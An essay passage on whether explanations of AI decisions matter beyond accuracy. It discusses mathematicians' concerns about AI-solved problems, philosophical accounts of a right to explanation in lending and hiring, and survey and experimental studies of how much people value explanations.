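On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics as a whole might be about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

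The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, sometimes for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now announce solutions so quickly that nobody has time to isolate the new methods or connect them to earlier work. The signatories fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

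Mathematicians who have only the answer are in much the same position as Plato's traveller with a true opinion. But the declaration leaves open whether understanding is valuable for its own sake, since a profession's main goal can still be a means to something else. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says that understanding helps make life meaningful. What he calls a deeper reason for caring about it is that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If he is right, a world without understanding couldn't have all the same useful answers, except in a thought experiment.

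The declaration is about understanding mathematics, and mathematicians could understand a proof without understanding the network that found it. The declaration therefore gives them no reason to look inside the network, but its warning about proxies does apply to AI systems. An engineer whose bridge stayed up usually knew why it did, so the bridge was good evidence of her understanding. But AI developers can train a model that passes every test without knowing how it works, so a high score doesn't show that anyone understands the model.

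How much understanding matters for its own sake depends on what an activity is for. Mathematicians who had every answer but understood none of them would have failed at what the signatories consider the main task of mathematics. A bank exists to lend money, and it could do that well with a model nobody understood. The declaration's argument therefore applies much more to people who study AI as a science than to people who only use it. Even for scientists, the comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because a theorem stays true, while a company may replace its model next year.

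Mathematicians also disagree about what it means to understand mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces, but doesn't see this as necessarily bad.

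AI systems might also become such good teachers that any student could follow their proofs with ease. Pritchard's account implies that the student's understanding would then be worth less, because it would hardly be an achievement. Grimm's implies that it would be worth just as much, because the student would see how the parts of the proof depend on one another. Grimm's account seems better, although mathematicians might still miss the satisfaction of finding the proof themselves.

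## Does an unexplained decision wrong a person even when it is correct?

A bank may owe its reasons to the people it turns down. American lawyers have long argued about a similar duty, because the US Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Officials often have to hear a person and give her their reasons before they act against her. In *American Constitutional Law* (1978), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe argues that the rights to be heard and to be told why do more than prevent mistakes. He treats the right to be told why as distinct from any right to a different result. In his view, officials who consult someone about what they do to her treat her as "a person, rather than a thing".

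The US Supreme Court has usually paid more attention to mistakes. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, it weighed what the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Roughly, officials must provide the safeguard if

reduction in the risk of error × what the person stands to lose > cost of the safeguard

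If giving reasons has no chance of preventing an error, the left side is zero and officials need not give them. Tribe's view implies that this calculation is incomplete.

The Court came closer to Tribe in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), after Chicago schools had suspended two students without a proper hearing. It held that the schools had violated the students' rights even if the suspensions were justified. If they were justified, each student would get at most a dollar, as a token acknowledgment of the wrong, unless he proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed him, for example by causing distress. The Court also mentioned the importance to society of officials following proper procedures, so its reasoning did not rest on respect alone.

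### Participation, knowledge and actualization

In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Nathan Colaner applies a similar idea to AI. He gives three independent arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualization, that unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. The arguments are not equally strong when applied to the two applicants who were both rightly refused, only one of whom got an explanation.

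The argument from participation is close to Tribe's. People should take part in important decisions about their own lives, and nobody can take much part in a decision without knowing what it depends on. For a fair comparison, both applicants must have the same influence, so suppose each may send her bank any documents she likes, and each bank gives them exactly the weight they deserve. Only the first applicant knows her bank's objections, so only she can answer them. The other is like a defendant who may address the court but has not heard the charge. She seems to lack something, even if her documents have the same effect on the decision.

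This argument therefore still holds after the comparison, but it gives explanation a constitutive value, meaning that explanation is valuable as a part of participation. The argument applies only where people have a claim to take part, and it gives little reason to value an explanation that comes after the decision is final.

One version of the argument from knowledge starts with the fact that the bank knows a great deal about the applicant and acts on it, while she doesn't know what it has concluded about her. Colaner cites Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is accused of. Without an explanation, the applicant knows less about her own life, and if knowledge is good for its own sake, that is a real loss however contented she is. This value is intrinsic in the strict sense, but it is small, and it doesn't explain why the system would be dehumanising. Jongepier and Keymolen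 point out that there is a lot people don't know about Higgs particles, and nobody is to blame for that. Ignorance becomes an insult when somebody could have told her and chose not to, or arranged matters so that nobody could.

The argument from actualization can draw on Aristotle, whom Colaner also cites. Aristotle thought that people live well by exercising their human capacities, above all reason, and an inexplicable decision gives a person nothing to reason about. One such decision would hardly weaken anyone's judgement, and if a lifetime of them did, that would be an effect, which the comparison excludes. The remaining claim is that exercising reason is part of living well. But a person can exercise reason on chess or gardening, so the argument needs to show why she should also be able to exercise it on the institutions that govern her.

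### A just society that nobody understands

In *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh imagines an unjust society in which a trustworthy oracle predicts that sweeping changes will bring justice within five years. The changes turn out to be a central algorithm that allocates benefits and burdens and administers the laws, and it is too complex for anyone but oracles to understand. The citizens know that their society is now just, but they don't know why. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong with it.

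This is an equal-outcomes comparison for a whole society. Vredenburgh's earlier defence of a right to explanation relied on people using explanations to look after their interests, which these citizens have no need to do. Here she argues from an idea she finds in Hegel, that people are fully free only if they can see their institutions as worthy of endorsement. Everyone takes some stance towards their society, such as support, indifference or opposition. Vredenburgh calls this a practical orientation and thinks it should fit what the society is really like. Similarly, she thinks someone whose friend only pretends to care about her is better off knowing than enjoying the deception. On her view, people who cannot work out what their institutions are really like are alienated, even if the institutions are good.

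The analogy with the friend is weaker than it looks, because the deceived person has a false belief and the citizens don't. The oracle they trust is right, and the society they support deserves their support. Vredenburgh therefore also needs to claim that people should base their stance on reasons they can state for themselves. Her grounds are that such a stance is more truly a person's own, and that understanding guides people in situations nobody has told them about. A sceptic could count the second as a useful outcome, so her claim has to depend mainly on the first, which is plausible. Someone can learn from a critic that a painting is beautiful, but they can't really admire it until they see what is good about it.

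Vredenburgh's main concern is work, which takes up much of most people's lives. One of her examples is Ayesha, who does small online tasks from Hyderabad. Uber uses AI to check that a driver's selfie matches the photograph on record. If a driver has shaved off his beard and the software flags a mismatch, Ayesha may have to decide whether both pictures show the same man. Her instructions are clear, but workers like her often don't know what larger task they are contributing to, let alone whether it is worth doing. People who label images may not know that they are building a database, or what anyone will use it for. They usually work alone and may never speak to a manager or colleague who could tell them.

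Workers can also lose their sense of a job's purpose when software directs it. A hiring model that predicts who will stay for five years imposes one idea of a good employee on everyone, which may conflict with the staff's own. Uber has encouraged drivers with badges and misleading messages about demand, and has hidden a ride's destination and fare until they accept it. Unlike a driver directed by software, one who gets an unexplained order from a manager knows whom to ask about it.

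Showing people how a system works internally would do little about any of this. Vredenburgh thinks critics of AI have focused too much on technical opacity, because people mostly need to know a system's purpose and role. Details matter when they reveal that role. After Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of rejected applications doubled to more than a million in three years. The system treated any paperwork error as "failure to cooperate", and Vredenburgh thinks knowing this rule helps people see that the system served to police and punish the poor.

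She asks only that institutions make explanations available. Making everyone understand the institutions would cost too much and would interfere with people who would rather spend their time on something else. On this view, nobody has wronged a worker who has every chance to understand her workplace and doesn't bother.

### Duties between people who could trade places

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, start from the person who makes the decision. Following Korsgaard, they hold that a real duty must bind both sides. A small business owner can insist that a bank judge her application on its merits only if she would accept the same demand if she were the bank employee. Moral duties therefore hold between people who can share reasons and imagine themselves in each other's position. A machine can't put itself in the applicant's position, partly because it is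 not vulnerable as people are, so the duty falls on the bank employee who uses it.

Brand and Nannini argue that if the clerk approves an output he doesn't understand, the only reason he can give for it is that the AI produced it, and he has become an instrument of the system. An explanation lets him judge the system's grounds and adopt or reject them. Brand and Nannini describe the value of explainable AI as instrumental, but in their account it serves the relationship between clerk and applicant rather than a better result. On their view, a clerk who passes on a correct refusal that he can't explain has still failed the applicant.

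The clerk may have a better reason than Brand and Nannini allow. Suppose he knows that 95 of every 100 borrowers the system approved repaid their loans, and that it is just as reliable about refusals. He can tell the applicant so, and he would accept the same treatment if he applied for a loan himself. Doctors who prescribe lithium without knowing how it works reason in much the same way, and nobody thinks this makes them instruments of the drug. Brand and Nannini could answer that the clerk would give the same reason to everybody, approved or refused, so it isn't about this applicant and doesn't answer her question about herself.

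The reply works only if the explanation is true. Brand and Nannini say that reciprocity calls for accurate explanations and that researchers still debate whether post hoc methods supply them. If LIME gives the clerk a false account of the model and he sincerely adopts it, he can give her a reason, but it isn't why the bank refused her.

Jongepier and Keymolen think the duty to explain a decision is the same whether a person or a machine makes it. In their example, an overworked doctor rings a patient and tells her that she has a heart problem and needs surgery, but explains nothing. She has the same complaint as a patient who gets an unexplained diagnosis from a computer. On their account, people have a right to an explanation if the missing knowledge matters to something central in their lives and some person or institution is responsible for providing it. AI makes unexplained decisions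 more common because people usually understand it less well than they understand one another.

"Why?" can ask what caused something or what it was for. A man who orders a vegetarian meal might say that his parents were vegetarians, or that he wants to reduce emissions. An employee who has lost her job wants the second kind of answer, which a description of her manager's brain would not give her. A technically perfect account of a model may not give her that answer either.

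Jongepier and Keymolen explain what is wrong with withholding reasons by comparing it with lying. If someone borrows money and secretly intends to keep it, the lender agrees to a loan but in fact makes a gift. The philosopher Rae Langton says that deceit makes a person like a thing, because she cannot choose what she does. A patient who agrees to surgery without knowing the reasons for it is in a similar position. The choice was hardly hers, so by this argument she is wronged even if the operation is the right one and goes well. The argument applies less well to a rejected loan application, since the applicant may have nothing left to choose. Rubel, Castro and Pham's appeal to control over one's beliefs fits her case better.

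### Can a bank give reasons that its model does not have?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that anyone can satisfy these demands. Like Vredenburgh, she thinks people sometimes need to know the reason for a criterion, such as why a bank refuses mortgages to people with no long-term loan history. But asking for reasons means treating the decision-maker as a rational being, and a model is not one, so Taylor thinks asking a model for its reasons makes no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained.

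The obvious reply is that the bank owes the reasons. Jongepier and Keymolen note that when Congress wanted answers about Facebook, it summoned Mark Zuckerberg, not his algorithm. Taylor anticipates this reply. She accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy", through the company that uses it, but says that companies usually keep those reasons secret. That is a fair description of how companies behave, but it doesn't excuse them, because a secretive bank, unlike a cloud, could explain itself. Taylor herself accepts that people could sensibly ask a company for its reasons if it became more open.

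Her objection is stronger when the bank has no hidden reason to disclose. The bank can say why it wants to predict defaults, why it chose this model and which facts it refused to consider. But if the model learned on its own that a certain combination of facts predicts default, nobody at the bank had a reason for using that combination except that it predicted well. A clerk could write a plausible justification afterwards. Babic and colleagues, who ask only for a justification, would not mind that nobody had acted on it. This may be enough to defend the bank's policy, but it seems inadequate as an answer to the applicant, because she asked what counted against her and the clerk has given her only a possible reason.

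Taylor would rather judge automated systems by what they do. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, whatever produced the pattern. This is often the more practical way to find injustice. She leaves open how well it can serve the other aims people have for explanations. The two applicants' outcomes are identical, so her approach also can't detect a wrong that makes no difference to results. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that opaque systems could shrink the "space of moral reasons", roughly the part of life in which people ask one another for reasons and give them. That space would shrink further if everyone followed Taylor's advice.

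Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Jongepier and Keymolen can accept this, since on their view actuaries and bank managers owed explanations all along.

### Consideration without explanation

Perhaps the decision-maker owes the applicant something else. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern what to believe about a person, and others concern how to act on those beliefs. The failures they discuss include ignoring available evidence and relying on evidence that it is morally wrong to use. They think that using automated systems sometimes violates such duties, and that this counts heavily against opaque systems.

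A correct decision can still wrong someone. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant without opening her file, and she happens to be someone who would have defaulted. She has a serious complaint even though the result was right, and an explanation would not remove it. If the bank truthfully wrote, "We refused you because we had no time to read your application", she would understand the decision completely and still have the same complaint.

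The theory's implications for accurate models are less obvious. A model that uses every fact in the file may draw on more evidence than a tired clerk would. But a bank that doesn't understand its model may be unable to tell whether the model uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. The bank needs some understanding of the model as a means to doing its duty, because otherwise it can't know that it has given her proper consideration.

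Suppose a loan officer carefully studies everything the applicant sent, rightly refuses her and sends a letter that contains only the word "declined". An ombudsman she trusts confirms that the officer did his job well. She has had full consideration, so any remaining complaint must be that he reached a judgement about her and would not tell her what it was. Many people would feel this, though far less strongly than they would resent the unopened file. Consideration seems to be most of what a bank owes her, but not all of it.

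### What a lottery withholds

Fair lotteries are a problem for anyone who thinks people are always owed reasons. If ten patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, a hospital might draw lots. The nine losers can't learn why the winner's name came up instead of theirs, because there is no reason. Yet the hospital doesn't seem to have wronged them.

The hospital can still tell each patient who loses the draw that there was one kidney, that her claim was as strong as anyone's and that the draw gave everyone the same chance. That answer is complete and respectful. The hospital had no reason for choosing one patient over another, so it isn't withholding one. A bank that refuses a loan without explanation does have grounds, or at least its model relied on something in the applicant's record, so there is an answer it fails to give.

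Losing a draw also implies no judgement of the person who lost. But when a decision is supposed to be a judgement, leaving it to chance is wrong. If a jury tossed a coin and happened to convict a guilty man, the verdict would be correct, but he would still have been entitled to a trial. A lottery is acceptable partly because the people in it can know that it is one. If the hospital drew lots but told the losers that doctors had compared their cases, it would wrong them even though the draw was fair.

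Some automated decisions depend more on luck than they appear to. Suppose a bank has two models that are equally accurate overall, but one would approve a certain applicant and the other would refuse her. Her result depends on which model the bank happened to choose. If the bank tells her that her record makes her a bad risk, it hides the role of luck. It would treat her with more respect by admitting that her case was borderline and that it had to draw the line somewhere.

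### Is it understanding that people are owed?

If a bank sends an applicant a clear and honest explanation and she throws the letter away unread, she doesn't understand the decision, but the bank has not wronged her. If another bank refuses to explain why it turned her down, she might still work out exactly why from internal files published by a journalist. That bank has nonetheless behaved as if it didn't have to answer to her. So the value that Tribe, Brand and Nannini describe lies mainly in being treated as someone to whom others owe reasons, not in understanding.

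The two are related. A bank that wrote to her in a language she couldn't read would only be pretending to give reasons, so it must give reasons she could understand if she tried. It also can't honestly give reasons it doesn't know. If it uses a model nobody understands to make its lending decisions, it makes itself unable to fulfil its duty to give reasons, even if every decision is correct.

Vredenburgh's argument is the main exception, because it depends on what a person understands about the institutions she lives under, regardless of who she learned it from. The applicant who reads the leaked files has good grounds for judging the bank, while the one who threw away her letter doesn't.

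It is still unclear how much the duty to give reasons should weigh against better results. Suppose a bank could give honest reasons to 1,000 refused applicants by switching to a readable model, but would then refuse ten more people who would have repaid. Those ten would lose a home or a business so that the others could get an honest explanation, and it is hard to believe that respect requires this. The balance would be different for a decision about prison or the custody of a child, where a person has a much stronger claim to know what others hold against her. Often there is no such trade-off, because an official knows his reasons and doesn't state them.

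## What do people want when they ask for an explanation?

Loan applicants should have some say in whether 1,000 honest letters are worth ten wrongly refused loans. Researchers have asked the public how much they value explanations, but the answers don't always show why people value them. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may hope to get the loan next time, or she may simply want to know.

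An experimenter can tell these motives apart by offering people information that can't affect anything they do. Such information is worth nothing by Good's formula, so someone who cares only about results shouldn't pay anything for it.

### Paying for useless information

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments in which a total of 80 people played a long series of lotteries, each paying 20 cents or nothing with equal chances. While waiting for each result, players could choose which of two sets of five cards to watch turn over one by one. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. In the other, the colours meant nothing. The players knew that the results were already fixed, so the informative cards could only let them learn the result a few seconds early.

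These cards were sometimes free and sometimes cost 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only if the player won. At 5 cents, choosing them cut a player's expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5. People nearly always chose the informative cards when they were free and did so less often as the price rose, but some still chose them at 5 cents. On average, players in the first experiment gave up 2.9% of their available winnings, and those in the second gave up almost the same. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* reports that in later experiments of this kind, people have made physical efforts and even endured pain to learn the result of a lottery early.

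Bennett and colleagues conclude that people assign an intrinsic value to information, meaning a value beyond any money it brings, which is a looser sense than the philosophers'. They explain this value by people's dislike of prolonged uncertainty. A model that includes this dislike described 37 of the 40 players in the first experiment better than a model of people who care only about money. But if that explanation is right, the players were buying relief from uncertainty, which is an outcome. Starlings and pigeons also give up rewards for early news they can't use, so the preference doesn't have to come from a judgement about what is worth having.

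These experiments used lotteries rather than AI systems, and the players learned only whether they had won, whereas a rejected loan applicant already knows the result and is asking for the reasons. A closer test would offer to sell explanations to rejected applicants who could never apply again. It would also need to offer some of them an equally comforting letter with no information, to see whether they were paying for the reasons or the comfort.

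### Do job applicants only want mistakes corrected?

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) used a different method. If applicants want a right of appeal only because it might overturn a mistake, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. In the study, 1,919 American job seekers each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and which safeguards they offered. The table shows how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen.

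| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with help from AI | 27.2 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

An appeal has three times as many mistakes to correct when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejects 10%. If the appeal's value rose in proportion, it would add about 8 points at the lower error rate and 23 at the higher one. The actual difference was almost certainly less than 3 points. The job seekers had noticed the error rates, since these strongly affected their choices, so they seem to have wanted the appeal for more than the mistakes it would correct. But Wang and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that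 people expected a careless employer to run a careless appeal.

The value job seekers placed on an explanation also stayed about the same at every error rate, but this is weaker evidence about their motives. An explanation can help someone write a better application next time, and it does that just as well if the rejection was correct, so a purely practical applicant could value it equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. The job seekers were also making hypothetical choices in which no safeguard took time or effort, as real appeals do.

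### Explanation or accuracy?

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people, mostly in the United States. When asked how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately", people usually rated it more than moderately important. Explainability mattered most to them for decisions such as parole and least for sorting photographs. Their ratings fell only slightly as the system's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

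Other participants had to move a slider between a completely accurate system that was not at all explainable and a completely explainable system that was not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, but only modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. They favoured it more when the stakes were high, although high stakes had also made people want explanations more. The slider is a crude measure, because a system that is not at all accurate is of little use. A hospital is more likely to be choosing between a system that gets 90 answers in 100 right and a more explainable one that gets 88 right.

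Hospital patients seemed to reverse this preference when they were offered a milder trade-off. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the question, 70% preferred a highly accurate system whose decisions they could follow to an even more accurate one whose decisions they couldn't. The share ranged from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America. But both systems sounded good, and patients weren't told how many more diagnoses the explainable one would miss. Many of them might have answered differently if they had been.

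People who had longer to think about it put accuracy ahead of explainability in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. Outside healthcare, the jurors valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. In the healthcare scenarios, between 86% and 92% of them favoured accuracy, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, which contrasts the juries with a survey of dermatology patients. In that survey, explainability had a weight of 26.6% in patients' preferences and accuracy only 20.6%. Such weights depend on the options, though, because accuracy can't make much difference to which system people pick if all of them are fairly accurate.

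Choice experiments avoid some of these problems by stating how accurate each system is. Wang and colleagues found that an explanation moved choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by nine percentage points. That is a large effect, but it's an average across many hypothetical choices, not an amount anyone agreed to pay. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of choice experiments, found that people were generally willing to pay most for performance and usability features. For example, they would pay between 8 and 26 cents more, per month or per visit, for each additional 1% of diagnostic accuracy.

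So Nussberger and colleagues' result holds up only in part. People tend to choose accuracy when they would lose a lot of it or have considered the trade-off carefully, but many will give up a small or unspecified amount for an explanation. A preference for explanations also does not show that people want them for their own sake. The British jurors wanted them partly so that individuals and society could learn from decisions and improve their prospects.

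### Being heard and given reasons

Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people care about how others reach a decision as well as about its result. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker attributed this to people's wish to influence the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that a fair procedure also shows people that they have standing in the group. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lind and others in which people judged a decision fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. The study resembles the equal-outcomes comparison, but it measures how people feel, not whether anyone has wronged them.

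Fair procedures also make bad news easier to accept. *High procedural fairness* reports that an organisation loses less of its employees' support after an unfavourable result when they think the procedure was fair. Lind and Tyler found that procedures affect attitudes to authorities and institutions more strongly than attitudes to a particular result. A rejected applicant might therefore think better of the bank for explaining its decision but be just as unhappy about the loan.

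Explaining an algorithm can also make people less satisfied. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks within 23 groups, 71 people in all, based on how much each person said they wanted each item. Participants would take their shares home. The researchers then explained the algorithm's method and showed everyone a table of who had wanted what and who had got it. Finally, the groups could discuss the division and change it. Participants rated the division's fairness after each stage.

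The explanation reassured some people and upset others. One woman who had received more than her share wondered whether the other person had given her everything because she was a woman. The table showed that he had wanted only a few particular things. Some people who got their first choice had assumed that everybody did, and thought the division less fair once they saw that others had done badly. A few realised that they disagreed with the definition of fairness the algorithm used. These people were using the explanation to judge the decision, which is one of the main reasons for giving explanations, though a researcher who counted only how many people accepted the result would have recorded this as a failure.

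The figures also made some participants reluctant to object. One found it hard to complain about not getting what she wanted, because everyone could see that she had received her second choice. Others decided that any unfairness was their own fault for entering their preferences badly.

The chance to change the division had a more consistent effect. Every group thought the result was fair after this stage, although only 22% of the groups had changed anything. Some participants had tried to improve on the algorithm's division and found that they couldn't. Others valued hearing why someone wanted an item, for example as a snack for a flight. However, all the groups went through the stages in the same order, and they discussed the division in the same stage in which they could change it, so the experiment can't show whether discussion or control mattered more.

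### Reasons with nothing in them

If people mainly want to feel respected, any reason might satisfy them. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested this at a photocopier, where an experimenter asked people waiting to copy if he or she could use the machine first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one, such as being in a rush, and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the experimenter had only a few pages, the empty reason worked almost as well as the real one. When the job was bigger, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

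This study's results for bigger requests contradict the claim, for which it is often cited, that any "because" will do. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) criticises how people have interpreted the study and raises the question of replication. Letting someone go first at a photocopier is also a small favour, so the study is a weak basis for conclusions about loans or prison sentences.

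Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tried something similar with official decisions. They asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate the fairness of letters about refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. In one case, a mother learns that her daughter did not get a place at a bilingual daycare centre. Some participants saw only the refusal. Others also saw an empty reason (the office had followed the "applicable regulations"), the general rule, or a reason specific to her case, such as that the centres she had chosen were full. Half of the letters came from a human official and half from an automated system.

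On a seven-point scale, the empty reason raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by 0.30 points, while a specific reason raised it by 1.22. For human decisions, the figures were 0.39 and 0.82. An empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of a specific one when a machine decided, and nearly half when a person did. Perhaps people assume that an official who mentions the regulations has read them. Specific reasons also reduced the advantage of human decisions over automated ones from almost 0.6 points to about 0.2. The participants were judging letters to other people, and someone whose own child had no daycare place would probably read them more critically.

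People seem to read explanations more carefully when they have a reason to. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that attention to an AI system's explanation depended on how surprising it was. Its researchers also suspect, from their experience with chatbots, that people often notice that an answer has a source without taking in what the source says.

Human review can reassure people even when it is cursory, much as an empty reason can. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought an algorithm's decision was less fair than a human judge's, but the difference disappeared overall if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even with minimal scrutiny. A court could therefore look fair without checking the recommendations properly.

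But an empty reason usually satisfies people because they take it for a real one. This doesn't make real reasons worthless, just as medicine isn't worthless because a patient may feel better after a sugar pill. If the mother learned that the office put the same sentence about regulations in every letter, she would probably feel cheated, which suggests that she wanted a real reason and not just the feeling of having received one.

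The lottery players' behaviour is equally weak evidence in the other direction. People want many things for their own sake that aren't worth having, such as cigarettes. A preference is better evidence of value if people still hold it once they know exactly what they are getting. Henning and Langenbach's participants could have rated the letters again after learning what each one left out, and the lottery players could have said whether, on reflection, they were glad to have paid.
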